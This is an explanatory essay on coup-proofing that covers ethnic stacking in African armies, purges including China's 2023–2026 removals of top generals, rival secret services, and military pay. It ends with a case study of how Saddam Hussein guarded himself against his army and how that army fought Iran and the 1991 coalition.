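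For a field army, the group's absolute size matters more than its share of the population. Quinlivan considers a division with about 10,000 lower-ranking troops, all men aged 20 to 39 from one community. If men of that age make up 13.9 percent of the community, as they did of Iraq's population, the community needs about 72,000 members to fill the division, even if every man of that age joins. A tribe with 0.1 percent of the population would be that large only in a country of some 72 million people, several times Iraq's population. One division is also a small army compared with Syria's, which had nine.

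A ruler who reserves the commands that matter most in a coup for his own community ends up with officers from that community leading soldiers from several others. The soldiers may obey in a war against a foreign state but hesitate when ordered to act against a crowd from their own town.

### What ethnic armies did to coups in Africa

Ethnic stacking means filling key units and commands with members of the ruler's own ethnic, religious or tribal group. If it binds officers to the ruler, it should reduce coups. Early comparisons across countries couldn't settle whether it did. Harkness (2016), in *The ethnic army and the state*, notes that they found little consistent evidence linking ethnicity to coups, which led later researchers to pay ethnicity less attention.

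Kristen Harkness, a political scientist at the University of St Andrews, used archives in Africa, Europe and the United States, along with published histories, to collect data on African armies and on how rulers manipulated the ethnic make-up of their security forces. She reports her main test in *Statistical Tests* (2018), a chapter of her book on ethnic armies and coups. After independence, countries where rulers set out to build an ethnic army from a diverse officer corps had nearly four times as many coup attempts as others.

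Her explanation is that stacking threatens the officers it excludes while they still have troops. ADF's *Ethnic Stacking Fuels Coups* (2020) quotes her as saying that the process "likely inspires resistance from out-group officers" and destabilizes governments, at least in the short term. An officer who sees colleagues from his group losing their commands may expect to lose his own, which gives him a reason to act while he may still have a battalion behind him.

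Amin's coup in Uganda closely fits the pattern of officers rebelling because they expect to be excluded for their ethnicity. By 1971, Langi and Acholi soldiers made up about 75 percent of the army. Amin, who belonged to neither group, claimed that Obote and senior police and army officers had secretly met and decided to use these soldiers to disarm and purge everyone else. Amin had a motive to invent the meeting, since it made his coup look like self-defence, but an outsider in such an army could expect exclusion without proof of a meeting. Once in power, Amin filled the army with fellow Kakua, Nubians and rebels from southern Sudan. He faced at least seven coup attempts and several ethnic rebellions before Tanzania's army drove him out.

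The figure of nearly four times comes from comparing countries, and some rulers probably stacked their armies because they already expected a coup. De Bruin's findings on new security forces are open to the same objection. Harkness's theory explains why ethnic armies also cause trouble when a government tries to undo them, which this objection does not.

She found that dismantling ethnic armies during the later period of democratization was also destabilizing. ADF reports that the risk of a coup rises from under 20 percent to almost 90 percent when an election brings in a leader whose ethnicity differs from that of an existing ethnic army. The officers, who were the old ruler's favourites, expect the new president to treat them as the old one treated others, and they command nearly all the units that could stop them from acting. Africa has not had many such elections, so the exact percentages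 are less reliable than the direction of the change. A ruler who builds an ethnic army may therefore leave behind an army that will not accept a successor from any other group.

Lindemann's *The Ethnic Politics of Coup Avoidance* argues that countries are most likely to avoid coups when the government and the army share the same ethnic bias or are both ethnically balanced. It compares Zambia, which had never had a successful coup, with Uganda, which had four under Obote's governments and the Uganda National Liberation Front, the coalition that took over after Amin. The two cases illustrate the argument but are too few to test it. If it is right, a ruler who has finished filling the officer corps from his own group may be as safe as one with a balanced army. The danger would come while he is replacing officers, and again when someone from another group takes office.

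Money from abroad may help a ruler keep the army quiet while he reshapes it. Kocabaş (2024), in *Essays on the Effects of United Nations Peacekeeping Participation on Civil-Military Relations*, found that African governments that send many troops to UN peace operations are more likely to stack their armies. Peacekeeping brings income and professional benefits, and Kocabaş suggests that leaders use these to strengthen allied ethnic groups in the army. Governments that send a large part of their army abroad are also less likely to set up counterweights, perhaps because some rulers use peacekeeping money instead and so avoid the expense and resentment that a rival force would bring. The link between peacekeeping and stacking could also run the other way, if governments with stacked armies are more willing to send troops away because they need them less at home or trust them more abroad.

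Communities that lose their place in the army through stacking may rebel, so a ruler may be reducing the risk of a coup but increasing the risk of a civil war.

### Purges

A ruler who waits for posts to fall vacant can install loyal officers only slowly. He can create vacancies with a purge, removing officers whose loyalty he doubts. Rulers have reason to worry about the people around them. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed 205 of them, and popular uprisings removed 32.

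A coup depends on personal ties. The plotter has to know which commanders will follow him and which will keep quiet, and he learns this over years of serving with them. A purge breaks those ties, and the replacements are often strangers to one another who owe their promotion to the ruler. The purge also shows the remaining officers what happens to people the ruler distrusts.

Koga (2013) argues in *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships* that purging officers makes a ruler safer later but may provoke his rivals to attack at once. Koga collected data on military purges under 438 dictators in 110 authoritarian countries between 1969 and 2003, and found that rulers are more likely to purge when their rivals are temporarily less able to mount a coup, such as just after a coup.

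Secrecy and speed make it less dangerous to remove a general, because one who hears of the plan beforehand, as Amin claimed to have done, can call out his troops before police arrive at his house. A ruler who arrests one general also alarms the man's friends and protégés, and may decide he has to remove them too. Purges can therefore grow well beyond the officers the ruler distrusted at first.

Purges also remove knowledge that takes decades to replace. Rulers fear officers with large followings, who often gained them by commanding troops in battle. Their replacements may be loyal but lack that experience. The officers who remain become more careful about what they tell the ruler, because bad news can look like criticism and arguing with an order can make them seem unreliable.

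Egorov and Sonin connect these costs in a later model of non-democratic politics. Repression reduces the threat to the ruler, but it also makes losing power worse for him, since a ruler who has imprisoned or killed many people can expect harsher treatment if he falls. He therefore puts more weight on loyalty in appointments and gets worse advice as a result. They apply the model to disasters such as Mao's Great Leap Forward, when better-informed subordinates had no chance to stop a decision. These were failures of economic policy. In an army, the same process would show up mainly in war.

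### China's generals, 2023 to 2026

China's recent removals of senior officers show how hard it can be to tell why a ruler is purging his army. The Chinese Communist Party controls the army through the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. The commission had seven members when it was formed after the 2022 party congress. China dismissed one of them, the defence minister Li Shangfu, in October 2023, and later removed Miao Hua, who ran the army's political work, and He Weidong, a vice-chairman.

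In January 2026, the authorities announced investigations into Zhang Youxia, the senior vice-chairman, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff. AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026) reports that they were removed from the state commission on 28 August, which left Xi and only one other active member, Zhang Shengmin (The Free Press Journal, *Xi Jinping Cleanses High Command*). In September, the party's Politburo expelled Zhang Youxia and Liu from the party and the army. Li (2026), in *China Ousts 4 More Senior Military Commanders In Widening Purges*, cites a February estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, that China had probably purged more than 100 senior commanders since 2022.

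Zhang was a good choice of deputy according to the theories of loyalty. His father was a close comrade of Xi's father, and observers regarded him as Xi's most important ally in the army. He was also unusually experienced, having fought in the 1979 war with Vietnam. Mint's *China expels 2 top generals ‘disloyal’ to CCP* notes that he and Liu were the only two members of the commission with combat experience. These ties did not keep Xi's trust, or at least did not protect Zhang when he lost it.

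The authorities gave two reasons for the expulsions, corruption and political disloyalty. They accused Zhang of taking large bribes in return for help with promotions, and said the sums in both generals' cases were exceptionally large. In unusually severe language, they also accused both men of forming "cliques and factions" and of disloyalty to the party. The two charges overlap, because a general who sells promotions gains officers who owe their careers to him as well as money. Xi could want to remove such a network because it was corrupt, because it was loyal to someone else, or both.

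Corruption alone doesn't explain well why these officers were targeted. If bribery was as common in the army as the number of cases suggests, somebody had to decide which offenders to pursue. Okezone's *Pembersihan Militer Tiongkok, Jenderal Senior Sekutu Dekat Xi Jinping Ikut Dicopot* (2026), an Indonesian report, cites analysts who think the campaign began mostly with graft and irregular procurement but has become more political. It also says that the removal of Zhang's protégés and of officers linked to Miao has strengthened Xi's control.

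Another argument is that the purge is meant to make the army fight better. Officers who bought their rank may be poor commanders, and corrupt procurement can leave troops with bad equipment. If so, the disruption may be worth it for a better army in a few years. In the short term, though, the purge has removed the most experienced men. By late October 2026, five of the commission's seven seats were still empty, and dozens of relatively junior officers had moved into senior posts in the commission, the regional commands and the services. The Straits Times' *China's purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026) raises the same concern, especially about Taiwan. The purge hasn't stopped routine operations, and China has increased its deployments around Taiwan and in disputed waters. But sending out ships and aircraft is much easier than running a war, and it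 doesn't show how the new commanders would perform in one.

The available evidence suggests that control was at least one of Xi's aims. The party accused the generals of disloyalty, and a leader concerned mainly with readiness would probably have filled the commission's seats sooner. Li also cites a report in *The Epoch Times*, a newspaper hostile to the party, in which unnamed insiders claimed that Beijing would charge Zhang with corruption to distract from a power struggle. The September notice doesn't fit that claim well, because it made the political accusations openly. But outsiders have seen only the party's announcements, not the evidence behind them, and no coup attempt is publicly known. Xi may have feared a coup, or he may have wanted generals who would carry out his orders without resistance or delay. By Quinlivan's definition, only a purge meant to prevent a coup counts as coup-proofing.

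## Do secret police and high pay keep officers loyal?

Officers who plan a coup hide it, so a ruler needs informers inside the army to know whom to purge. He also has to worry about whoever collects the reports, because a security chief who knows which officers are restless is well placed to lead them. In June 1973 Nazim Kzar, the security chief of Iraq's ruling Baath party, came close to overthrowing the government, although Quinlivan describes the attempt as badly organized and short of political support. Kzar got so far partly because he was the regime's only security chief.

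### Several services, one ruler

Rulers usually deal with this danger by giving several services the same job. In Syria under Hafez al-Asad, Military Intelligence, Air Force Intelligence and the civilian General Intelligence Directorate could each work at home and abroad. Quinlivan lists nine Syrian security agencies, one of them a bureau of the ruling party. With this much overlap, a general who befriends the head of one service still has to worry about the others.

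The services also have to report to the ruler separately. If they all answered to the interior minister, he could suppress reports of a plot or join it himself. Asad ran his government largely by telephone, and one biographer thought that only security chiefs, perhaps three or four of them, were allowed to ring him. A chief who kept quiet about a conspiracy had to expect that another chief would call.

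The services depend on informers, whom they recruit with cash, privileges and threats. Quinlivan notes that Iraq's services recruited both in the groups the regime suspected and in those it relied on. Informers make large plots especially hard to keep secret. If one person in twenty would report an invitation to join a coup, a plot that needs ten recruits has about a 60 percent chance of staying secret (0.95 multiplied by itself ten times), and a plot that needs thirty has about a 21 percent chance. Real plotters do better because they approach their friends, but a parallel military makes them bring in more units, and so more people they don't know well. Even a few informers can prevent a plot from forming, since officers who can't tell who is reporting on them are afraid to sound one another out.

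Many members of the security services have their own reason to stay loyal, because they have arrested or tortured people and can't expect mercy if the regime falls. When Kurdish rebels took an Iraqi prison defended by 300 secret policemen and guards, none of the defenders survived.

Secret police give the ruler plenty of accusations, but they may not be accurate. A service that never finds a plot looks lazy or disloyal, so its chief has reason to exaggerate. A ruler who can't check the reports may then purge officers who were no threat to him.

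### Political officers

Communist states have also placed party representatives inside army units. The Bolsheviks did this during the Russian civil war, when they needed the skills of former tsarist officers but didn't trust them. A political commissar served beside the commander, and orders needed both their signatures. The Soviet leadership gave commanders sole authority in 1942 and kept political officers as their deputies. In China's army, the commander and the political commissar of a regiment or larger unit still hold equal rank and share responsibility for it.

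Unlike a secret agent in a regiment, who can only watch and report, a commissar with real authority can refuse to approve an order. A commander who wants to march on the capital therefore has to win him over or arrest him. The soldiers also know that the commissar speaks for the party, which makes it harder for the commander to pass off a coup as a legitimate order.

However, a commissar lives and works beside the officer he is supposed to check, and over the years he may come to share that officer's grievances. The political officers also have their own hierarchy, and its chief can build up a following. In China that chief was Miao Hua, one of the officers Xi Jinping purged. A ruler also needs a disciplined party with enough trained members to staff every unit, which most military dictators lack. The party doesn't have to be communist. Chiang Kai-shek put political commissars in the Nationalist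 army on Taiwan, against American military advice.

### Watching officers and watching the public

Security services that are good at watching officers may be bad at watching everyone else. Greitens (2013), in *Coercive Institutions and State Violence under Authoritarianism*, argues that a ruler can't design them to do both well. If he fears a coup, he wants services that are fragmented (split into rival organizations) and exclusive (recruited from a narrow group he trusts). If he fears popular unrest, he wants unified services with staff and informers in every part of society. In *Dictators and their Secret Police*, Greitens calls this choice the coercive dilemma and argues that a ruler chooses according to which threat worries him more when he takes power.

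Her argument is compatible with Quinlivan's view that competition keeps security services alert. Rival services may be good at finding a plot among a few hundred officers, because each wants to report it first. It is harder for them to learn that workers in a distant port are organizing a strike, because they don't share files and agents from the ruler's tribe may know nobody there.

Greitens argues that services with poor information use more violence. A service with good informers can arrest the leaders of a protest the night before. A service without good informers may not learn of the protest until the crowd is in the street, or may arrest and torture large numbers of people because it doesn't know which of them matter. Agents in fragmented and exclusive services also have more reason to be violent. Rival services compete to arrest the most enemies of the state, and agents from a small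 favoured group seldom have to hurt their own friends or neighbours.

The table gives the five regimes for which Greitens reports both how the ruler organized his services and how many people they employed.

| Regime | Organization of the security services | People in the country for each security employee |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Unified under one bureau from 1955 | 132 |
| East Germany | One ministry, the Stasi | 166 |
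| Philippines under Marcos, 1980s | Rival services, no coordinator | 1,120 |
| Chile, early 1970s | Rival services, no coordinator | 2,600 |
| Iraq under Saddam Hussein | Rival services, no coordinator | 5,090 |

The unified services were much larger for the size of the country, which fits the idea that they knew more about it but makes it hard to say whether their size or their structure made the difference. Five regimes is also a very small sample, and Greitens warns that staff numbers are only a rough guide, because some employees are clerks or bodyguards.

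Her main cases are Taiwan, the Philippines and South Korea, three anti-communist dictatorships of the Cold War. In Taiwan, Chiang Kai-shek's forces killed thousands of people in his early years in power, but the government executed almost nobody in the last two decades of authoritarian rule, after the services had come under a single bureau. In the Philippines, Ferdinand Marcos used the police to outmanoeuvre elite rivals and kept several services with no coordinator. Violence rose steadily, even as the services shrank relative to the population, from one employee for every 492 Filipinos in 1976 to one for every 1,120 in the 1980s. In South Korea, Park Chung-hee had four competing agencies, and his successor Chun Doo-hwan unified them under the Defense Security Command. Violence there rose and fell, and it differed between regions. The United States pressed all three governments to reduce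 abuses, so American pressure alone can't explain why their records differed.

Many scholars explain repression more simply, arguing that rulers use more violence when they face a greater threat. Greitens replies that rulers often misjudge threats, and that their security services are slow to change even when threats do. Still, killings in Taiwan may have fallen partly because the regime had already crushed its opponents, in which case a fragmented service might have killed fewer people too.

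Her evidence about the services is unusually good. She interviewed more than 140 people, and she told Columbia University's Weatherhead East Asian Institute that democratization in the 1980s had opened up documents and made the interviews possible. Relying on this access limited the cases she could study closely, since surviving dictatorships rarely open their files.

If Greitens is right, a ruler who starts by fearing his officers will find it hard to change course. He takes rivalry among his security chiefs as a sign of ambition and splits the services further, and the divided services don't collect the information that would show him the public was becoming the greater danger. She suggests that communist parties that took power by revolution could avoid the dilemma for a time because they began with few rivals in the elite, but that they faced it again when they had to choose a successor.

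### Pay, promotions and budgets

Security services make a coup harder to organize, while money can make officers less willing to attempt one. A well-paid officer has more to lose if a coup fails and less to gain if it succeeds. A bigger defence budget also pleases the army as an institution, because it pays for new weapons and more posts.

A ruler can also let officers make money outside the army, as Syria did by granting them import licences and tolerating smuggling. This costs the treasury less than higher salaries and makes their income depend on the ruler's favour. If the business is illegal, the ruler can also prosecute them for it.

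Promotions are cheaper still, but they lose their value if a ruler hands out too many. Many developing countries have large numbers of senior officers, some of whom have no political influence. Rulers can also use postings to stop a commander from building a following. Haile Selassie in Ethiopia and Kim Jong Il in North Korea controlled senior appointments themselves and moved commanders often, sometimes without warning.

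A ruler can cut off extra pay. In Syria, Asad's brother Rifaat commanded the Defence Companies, a parallel force around Damascus, and challenged Asad for power in 1984. After Rifaat backed down, Asad reduced the force and cut its soldiers' pay to the regular army's rate.

Some governments have preferred to keep the army poor and small. Powell (2012), in *Coups and Conflict*, gives the example of the early United States. Within six months of the end of the Revolutionary War, the government had cut its army to 700 men, and it later cut it to 80 privates guarding stores at two forts, under officers no higher than captain. An army that small is no threat to the government but can do little to protect it.

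### Generals and combat officers

Whether money prevents coups may depend on which officers get it. Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, distinguish coups by elite officers, who have a share in political power, from coups by combat officers, who don't. Most combat officers are of low or middle rank, but rank alone doesn't determine which group an officer belongs to. Colonel Nasser had no share in power when he and his allies overthrew Egypt's king in 1952, so that was a combat officers' coup, even though a general, Naguib, took part. By 1954 Nasser belonged to the ruling junta, so his move against Naguib was an elite officers' coup.

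In worldwide data for 1950 to 2017, combat officers led 286 of 477 coup attempts, or about 60 percent. Only 29 percent of those attempts succeeded, compared with 76.4 percent of attempts by elite officers. Elite officers therefore carried out about 146 of the 229 successful coups, although they led fewer attempts. They command more troops and find it easier to coordinate with one another.

Albrecht and Eibl (2018) used data on public spending and officers' salaries to test what prevents different kinds of coup in the Middle East and North Africa. Counterbalancing and devoting a larger share of spending to defence were more effective against coups by elite officers. Higher social spending reduced the risk of coups by combat officers. An earlier version, *Build Barracks, Not Schools!* (Albrecht and Eibl 2015), found much the same pattern, with military spending more weakly related to coup attempts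 by junior officers.

The difference makes sense if the two groups want different things. Senior officers benefit directly from a large defence budget, through the posts and contracts they control. A captain may see little of that money, but he notices if his parents can't afford a doctor or his brother can't find work. Combat officers live more like the rest of society, so they are more likely to share its grievances. Slow economic growth, which Gassebner and colleagues found to be a common trigger of coups, could anger them for the same reason.

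Albrecht and Eibl also found that political liberalization lowered the risk of coups by combat officers but made elite officers more likely to attempt one. Liberalization may resolve a captain's complaints while threatening a general's privileges.

A ruler who can't afford both kinds of spending has good reason to favour the generals. Worldwide, coup attempts by elite officers are on average about 2.6 times as likely to succeed as those by combat officers, so preventing them is worth more to him. Albrecht and Eibl concluded in 2015 that this gave rulers in the region a strong incentive to keep military spending high at the expense of social development. Favouring the generals leaves rulers exposed to combat officers, who led 36 of the 54 coup attempts worldwide between 2000 and 2017.

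### Does spending prevent coups, or follow the fear of them?

Using data from a wider set of countries between 1961 and 2008, Powell also concludes that coup-proofing as a whole is effective at preventing coups. His results are less informative about money in particular, because he treats the money and equipment an army receives as one form of coup-proofing, alongside divided forces and purges.

As with new guards, rulers often spend more when they already fear their officers, so comparing countries by their spending can be misleading. Suppose a ruler with restless officers faces a 10 percent chance of a coup attempt each year, and a secure ruler faces a 2 percent chance. The threatened ruler doubles army pay, which cuts his risk to 5 percent, while the secure ruler changes nothing. A comparison of the two countries would show more coup attempts where pay was higher, and a reader might conclude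 that high pay causes coups, even though the raise halved the risk.

Oil money can mislead in the opposite direction, by making high pay look more effective than it is. A ruler with growing oil revenue can raise army pay and also spend more on guards, informers and public services. If coups then become rarer, the other spending may be partly responsible. This matters for Albrecht and Eibl's results, because coup attempts in the Middle East and North Africa fell sharply after the late 1970s, when many of the region's rulers had large oil revenues. Their 2015 study controls for several other explanations, but budgets don't show how much a ruler feared his officers when he set their pay.

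## How did Saddam Hussein protect himself from his army, and how did that army fight?

Saddam Hussein used nearly every method described so far, and Iraq's oil revenue let him use them on a large scale. He helped lead the coup that brought the Baath party to power in July 1968, became president in 1979 and ruled until 2003. Luttwak had treated Iraq as one of the countries most prone to coups, but no coup removed Saddam. His army fought Iran for eight years without winning, lost Kuwait in six weeks in 1991, and collapsed in about three weeks when an American-led coalition invaded in 2003.

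The invasion also gave researchers access to the regime's files. A team working for the US Joint Forces Command studied the war from Saddam's side, and its results were published as the Joint Center for Operational Analysis' *Iraqi Perspectives Project* (2006). The team conducted more than 100 interviews, 23 of them with senior members of the regime, and went through thousands of captured documents and transcripts of hundreds of hours of secret recordings, according to *Report Provides Iraqi Leaders' Perspective of War*, an article from DVIDS, the US military's news service. The interviews are open to doubt because defeated generals have good reason to blame their dictator, and many of the best stories come from one man, Raad Hamdani, who commanded a corps of the Republican Guard. The recordings are harder to dismiss. In one from autumn 1990, Saddam tells his advisers that he has forbidden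 the intelligence services to draw conclusions about America from the press, because such analysis is his own speciality.

### Tikrit and the al-Bu Nasir

Saddam came from near Tikrit, a town on the Tigris north of Baghdad, and belonged to the al-Bu Nasir tribe. Tikritis held three of the five seats on the Revolutionary Command Council that ran the country after the 1968 coup, and two of the three were related. This embarrassed the Baath party, which had condemned tribalism as a remnant of colonialism, and in 1976 the leadership banned public figures from using names that showed their tribe, clan or home town. Quinlivan cites the historian Hanna Batatu, who wrote in 1978 that the Tikritis ruled through the party rather than the reverse.

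The party was still useful to Saddam because its files listed every member's tribal connections. He used this information to put trusted men in important posts and sideline those he doubted. Later he relied more openly on his family. He married two of his daughters to important officials, and one of these sons-in-law was the only person he consulted about invading Kuwait. But both sons-in-law fled to Jordan in 1995, and relatives killed them soon after they returned the next year.

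Saddam's tribe was too small to fill even one division, so he also had to recruit outside it. By 1982 the regime was specifically recruiting men from the Jubbur, a large Sunni tribe, for the Republican Guard. After 1991 tribal sheikhs swore public oaths of allegiance on behalf of their tribes and controlled local militias. Each time Saddam recruited more widely, he gained soldiers he knew less about.

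### From the border to the palace

Saddam arranged his forces in rings, with the regular army on the outside, the Republican Guard closer to Baghdad and the Special Republican Guard inside the city.

| Force | Strength in 1998 |
|---|---|
| Regular army | 3 armoured, 3 mechanised and 12 infantry divisions |
| Republican Guard | 2 armoured, 3 mechanised and 1 infantry division |
| Special Republican Guard | 4 brigades |
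| Special Forces | 2 brigades |

The regular army had three times as many divisions as the Republican Guard, but only six of them were armoured or mechanised, compared with five in the Guard. If every division counts equally, Iraq's effective number of ground forces was 1.6, between Syria's and Saudi Arabia's.

For much of the period Iraq also had the Popular Army, the Baath party's militia. It began for ideological reasons, as a mass force under party leadership meant as an alternative to the regular army. The first Baath government had tried something similar in 1963 and fell to the army within months. The militia had light weapons and little training, so it could hardly have stopped an armoured brigade. But it put armed party members all over the country, and it let party officials who had never been soldiers, including Saddam, wear a general's uniform.

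The Republican Guard was the real counterweight to the regular army. The Joint Center for Operational Analysis dates its creation to the war with Iran, but Quinlivan traces it to a small force that existed in the capital before 1968. Saddam restaffed that force with Baathists from the regular army and then, increasingly, with men from Tikrit. Because the Guard was meant only to defeat a coup in Baghdad, it could stay small, and in 1980 it was still a single large brigade.

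The Guard became a possible threat as it grew, so after the 1991 war Saddam formed the Special Republican Guard to protect himself from it. He took battalions from the Guard divisions that had survived the war and reshuffled the men to improve reliability. The new force had about 15,000 men and was the only one he allowed inside Baghdad.

Saddam was careful about who commanded the Special Republican Guard. Its last commander, Barzan Abd al-Ghafur, was his cousin. Iraq's defence minister told American interviewers that Barzan was also chosen because he wasn't clever enough to threaten the regime or brave enough to join a plot. The Washington Institute, an American think tank that also drew on interviews with Iraqi generals, describes the choice of commanders similarly. Barzan's rivals may have exaggerated, but he said the appointment made him sick because it was "the most dangerous job in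 the regime", and he spent most of the 2003 war in hiding. He closely fits Egorov and Sonin's model, in which dictators may choose mediocre viziers because able ones are more likely to betray them.

The bodyguards were inside all these rings, and Saddam chose those closest to him mainly from his relatives and his tribe. Quinlivan points out that a regime with so many victims must expect attempts at revenge, and that protecting the whole leadership takes a lot of men.

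### The services that watched the officers

In June 1973, when Nazim Kzar nearly overthrew the government, Iraq had one security chief. By the 1990s it had at least six services with overlapping jobs.

| Service | Who staffed it and whom it answered to | What it watched |
|---|---|---|
| General Security | Political police, first under the interior ministry and later under Saddam's office | The general population |
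| Iraqi Intelligence Service | Largely Baath party men, under Saddam's office | Exiles, foreign states and suspected opponents |
| Military Intelligence | Army officers, under Saddam's office | Foreign armies and Iraqi officers |
| Military Security Service | About 5,000 agents, independent of the other services | Every level of the armed forces |
| Special Security Organization | Largely men from Tikrit and nearby towns, under Saddam's younger son Qusay | Generals, ministers and the other services |
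| Republican Guard Security Office | A battalion-sized unit within the Guard | Guard officers' telephones, meetings, money and homes |

A general therefore had several sets of spies on his staff. Hamdani said that before a staff meeting he made sure all the spies were in the room, including those he wasn't supposed to know about. If one missed the meeting, he might report to Baghdad that the corps commander was holding secret talks. Hamdani held his most private conversations in the walled garden of a house. One source told the Americans that the services liked to have one officer in five reporting on the others.

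Competition probably kept these services alert to plots, but it also produced nonsense. In 2001 General Security sent Saddam a memorandum warning that the cartoon character Pokémon was part of a Zionist plot and that its name meant "I am Jewish" in Hebrew. Another document from the period contains a complaint that there were too few secret policemen to monitor the ones who watched Iraqis on the internet.

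### Why the plots failed

Kzar planned to have President Ahmad Hasan al-Bakr killed at Baghdad airport when he returned from a trip abroad. The plane arrived late and Kzar's men scattered. Kzar fled towards Iran with the ministers of defence and the interior as hostages, but troops caught him before he reached the border, and the regime executed him.

Saddam moved against the next plot, which may not have existed, before anyone had acted. In July 1979, soon after he became president, he called the party's leaders together and smoked cigars while his officials announced a conspiracy and read out names. Guards led 66 men from the hall. The Joint Center for Operational Analysis reports that the regime executed all of them, but other accounts put the dead at about 22. By one account, the men who replaced them in office had to form the firing squads, which would have made them accomplices. Tariq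 Aziz, later foreign minister, told the Americans that the killings had been unnecessary.

In July 1982 gunmen fired on Saddam's convoy in Dujail, a mostly Shiite town north of Baghdad, and missed him. The regime took revenge on the town and later sentenced 148 of its men and boys to death. A more serious danger came from men he had promoted. In January 1990 the security services uncovered a plot among Jubbur officers to kill him at a parade. The regime had courted the Jubbur tribe for recruits to the Guard, so these officers had access to Saddam that most plotters lacked.

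After Iraq's defeat in Kuwait, the coalition's Arab members expected Saddam to fall within six to eight months. Several coup attempts failed during the 1990s, at least one of them by members of the Republican Guard. In 1996 the Iraqi National Accord, an exile group with CIA support, recruited officers inside Iraq. Iraq's security services infiltrated the network and arrested more than a hundred people.

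An army general with a division near Basra would have had to move it hundreds of kilometres to the capital, past the Republican Guard. A Guard general was much closer, but more people were watching him, and he still needed help from someone inside Baghdad. Both had to recruit others despite the informers, and by the 1990s officers were avoiding even social visits in case the security services misunderstood them. Most plots seem to have failed during recruitment, before any unit moved, which supports Greitens's view that rival services are good at finding plots in the elite. But the public record consists mostly of plots the regime discovered, and Saddam was willing to invent charges against men he wanted to destroy.

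### The war with Iran

When Iraq invaded Iran on 22 September 1980, Saddam held back the Republican Guard because its job was to prevent a coup. Regular troops reached the Iranian city of Khorramshahr within days but couldn't drive out the Iranian infantry. The high command then gave the Guard brigade and a special forces brigade a rushed course in street fighting and sent them in, and Iraq took the city on 24 October. While the Guard was joining the battle, the regime sent one unit back to Baghdad to protect the leadership.

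A parallel military can hurt a country's war effort even when its soldiers are good, as happened at Khorramshahr. Iraq had troops able to help take the city, but Saddam held them back for the first weeks, when the Iranians were least prepared.

To find more men, the regime mobilized the Popular Army, which may have reached 650,000. It also brought back junior officers whom it had earlier purged from the regular army. But the militia had few heavy weapons and almost no practice working with tanks and artillery. Commanders mostly used it to guard rear areas and quiet parts of the front. When Iranian troops attacked it, it often collapsed, and many of its men became prisoners.

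Advice to Saddam also got worse. In 1982, when the war was going badly, he asked his ministers to speak frankly, and the health minister suggested that he step down until there was peace. One of the minister's relatives, who later ran Iraq's arms industry, said that Saddam had the minister taken away and sent his body home in pieces the next day. The remaining ministers all said that Saddam should stay.

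The Guard grew to about seven brigades by 1986. In February of that year, Iran captured the Fao peninsula at the southern tip of Iraq, and Hamdani wrote in his memoirs that 51,000 Iraqis died in the fighting there. On 15 March 1987 Saddam met his commanders and senior officials, who reportedly discussed whether Iraq's defensive strategy might lose the war. They decided to step up attacks on oil tankers, use more poison gas, and turn the Guard and other elite units into a force that could go on the offensive.

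The Guard then expanded to 28 brigades, far more than Tikrit could fill. It recruited from many communities, drafted college students, and took able officers and soldiers from the regular army. For most of the war the regime had chosen Guardsmen chiefly because it trusted them, but Quinlivan describes the new recruitment as emphasizing proficiency.

### Did loosening the controls help?

In *Different Threats, Different Militaries*, the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge (2016) offers a theory of why a ruler might make this change. She looks at how an army promotes officers, how it trains, who gives orders, and how information moves. An army preparing for a conventional war promotes on merit, trains hard in both small and large units, lets commanders in the field make decisions, and encourages them to talk to one another and to their superiors.

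Each of these also makes a coup easier. A capable officer can plan one, and a large exercise gives him a reason to have armed troops on the road. If he can move his brigade without approval, he can send it to the palace, and if he talks freely to other commanders, he can find allies. So a ruler who fears his army is likely to promote mediocre men, restrict exercises, demand approval for every movement and keep commanders apart. Talmadge disagrees here with Quinlivan's view that good training makes officers less likely to attempt a coup.

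A foreign threat can persuade a ruler to relax his coup-proofing, although Talmadge expects him to do so slowly and only in part. She applied the argument to Iraq in an earlier article, *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance* (2013), and a book, *The Dictator's Army* (2015). In her account, Iraq fought badly early in the Iran-Iraq War because Saddam had organized the army to prevent coups, and fought better once he feared defeat enough to loosen the controls on training, promotion and command in selected units, above all the Republican Guard.

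The offensives of 1988 are the best evidence of how much the Iraqi army had improved since 1980, when it struggled to take one city. In April 1988 Iraqi forces retook Fao in less than two days, after Iran had held it for more than two years. They won further battles over the next three months, and in July Iran accepted a ceasefire. The Guard fought alongside regular army units in corps-sized formations, which required commanders from different forces to follow a common plan.

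The timing fits Talmadge's theory, since the army improved after a meeting at which Saddam and his commanders discussed possible defeat. The improvement was also slow to come, more than six years into the war. But at the same meeting they decided to use more gas, and by 1988 Iran was exhausted and had trouble finding volunteers. The units that got more freedom also got better equipment and better men, so it is hard to say how much the freedom itself contributed.

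Gas can't be the whole explanation, because Iraq had used it for years without winning battles like these. Releasing it just ahead of an attack by several divisions also takes planning and practice, which tight control prevents. Loosening the controls probably helped, though nobody can say by how much, and it helped Iraq with one kind of battle, attacks with limited aims that the Iraqis could prepare in detail. Quinlivan thinks armies with parallel forces have a chance in such operations if the ruler trusts the commanders and they receive information fast enough to keep up with events.

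Saddam kept his protection against a coup while giving some units more freedom. Those units were mostly in the Republican Guard, which he trusted more than the regular army, and part of the Guard continued to protect Baghdad.

### Defeat and revolt in 1991

In August 1990 the Republican Guard invaded Kuwait. Nizar al-Khazraji, the army's chief of staff, later said it invaded without his knowledge. With the war against Iran over, Saddam had little need of the regular army's advice. In September Khazraji told him that war with America was inevitable and that Iraq would lose. Saddam ended the meeting before Khazraji finished his report, and dismissed him before the war started.

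Saddam kept forces at home even as the coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in early 1991. The Guard's Baghdad Division seems to have stayed in or near the capital throughout the ground war, and other Guard infantry divisions that were forming nearby never went to Kuwait.

After the defeat, a revolt threatened the regime, rather than the coup that outsiders had predicted. Near Basra, in the south, soldiers retreating from Kuwait turned on the government, and the mostly Shiite population joined them. People who had seen the fighting carried the news up the main roads at a little over 100 kilometres a day, and the rising reached Karbala, just south of Baghdad, in six days. The Kurds in the north also rebelled.

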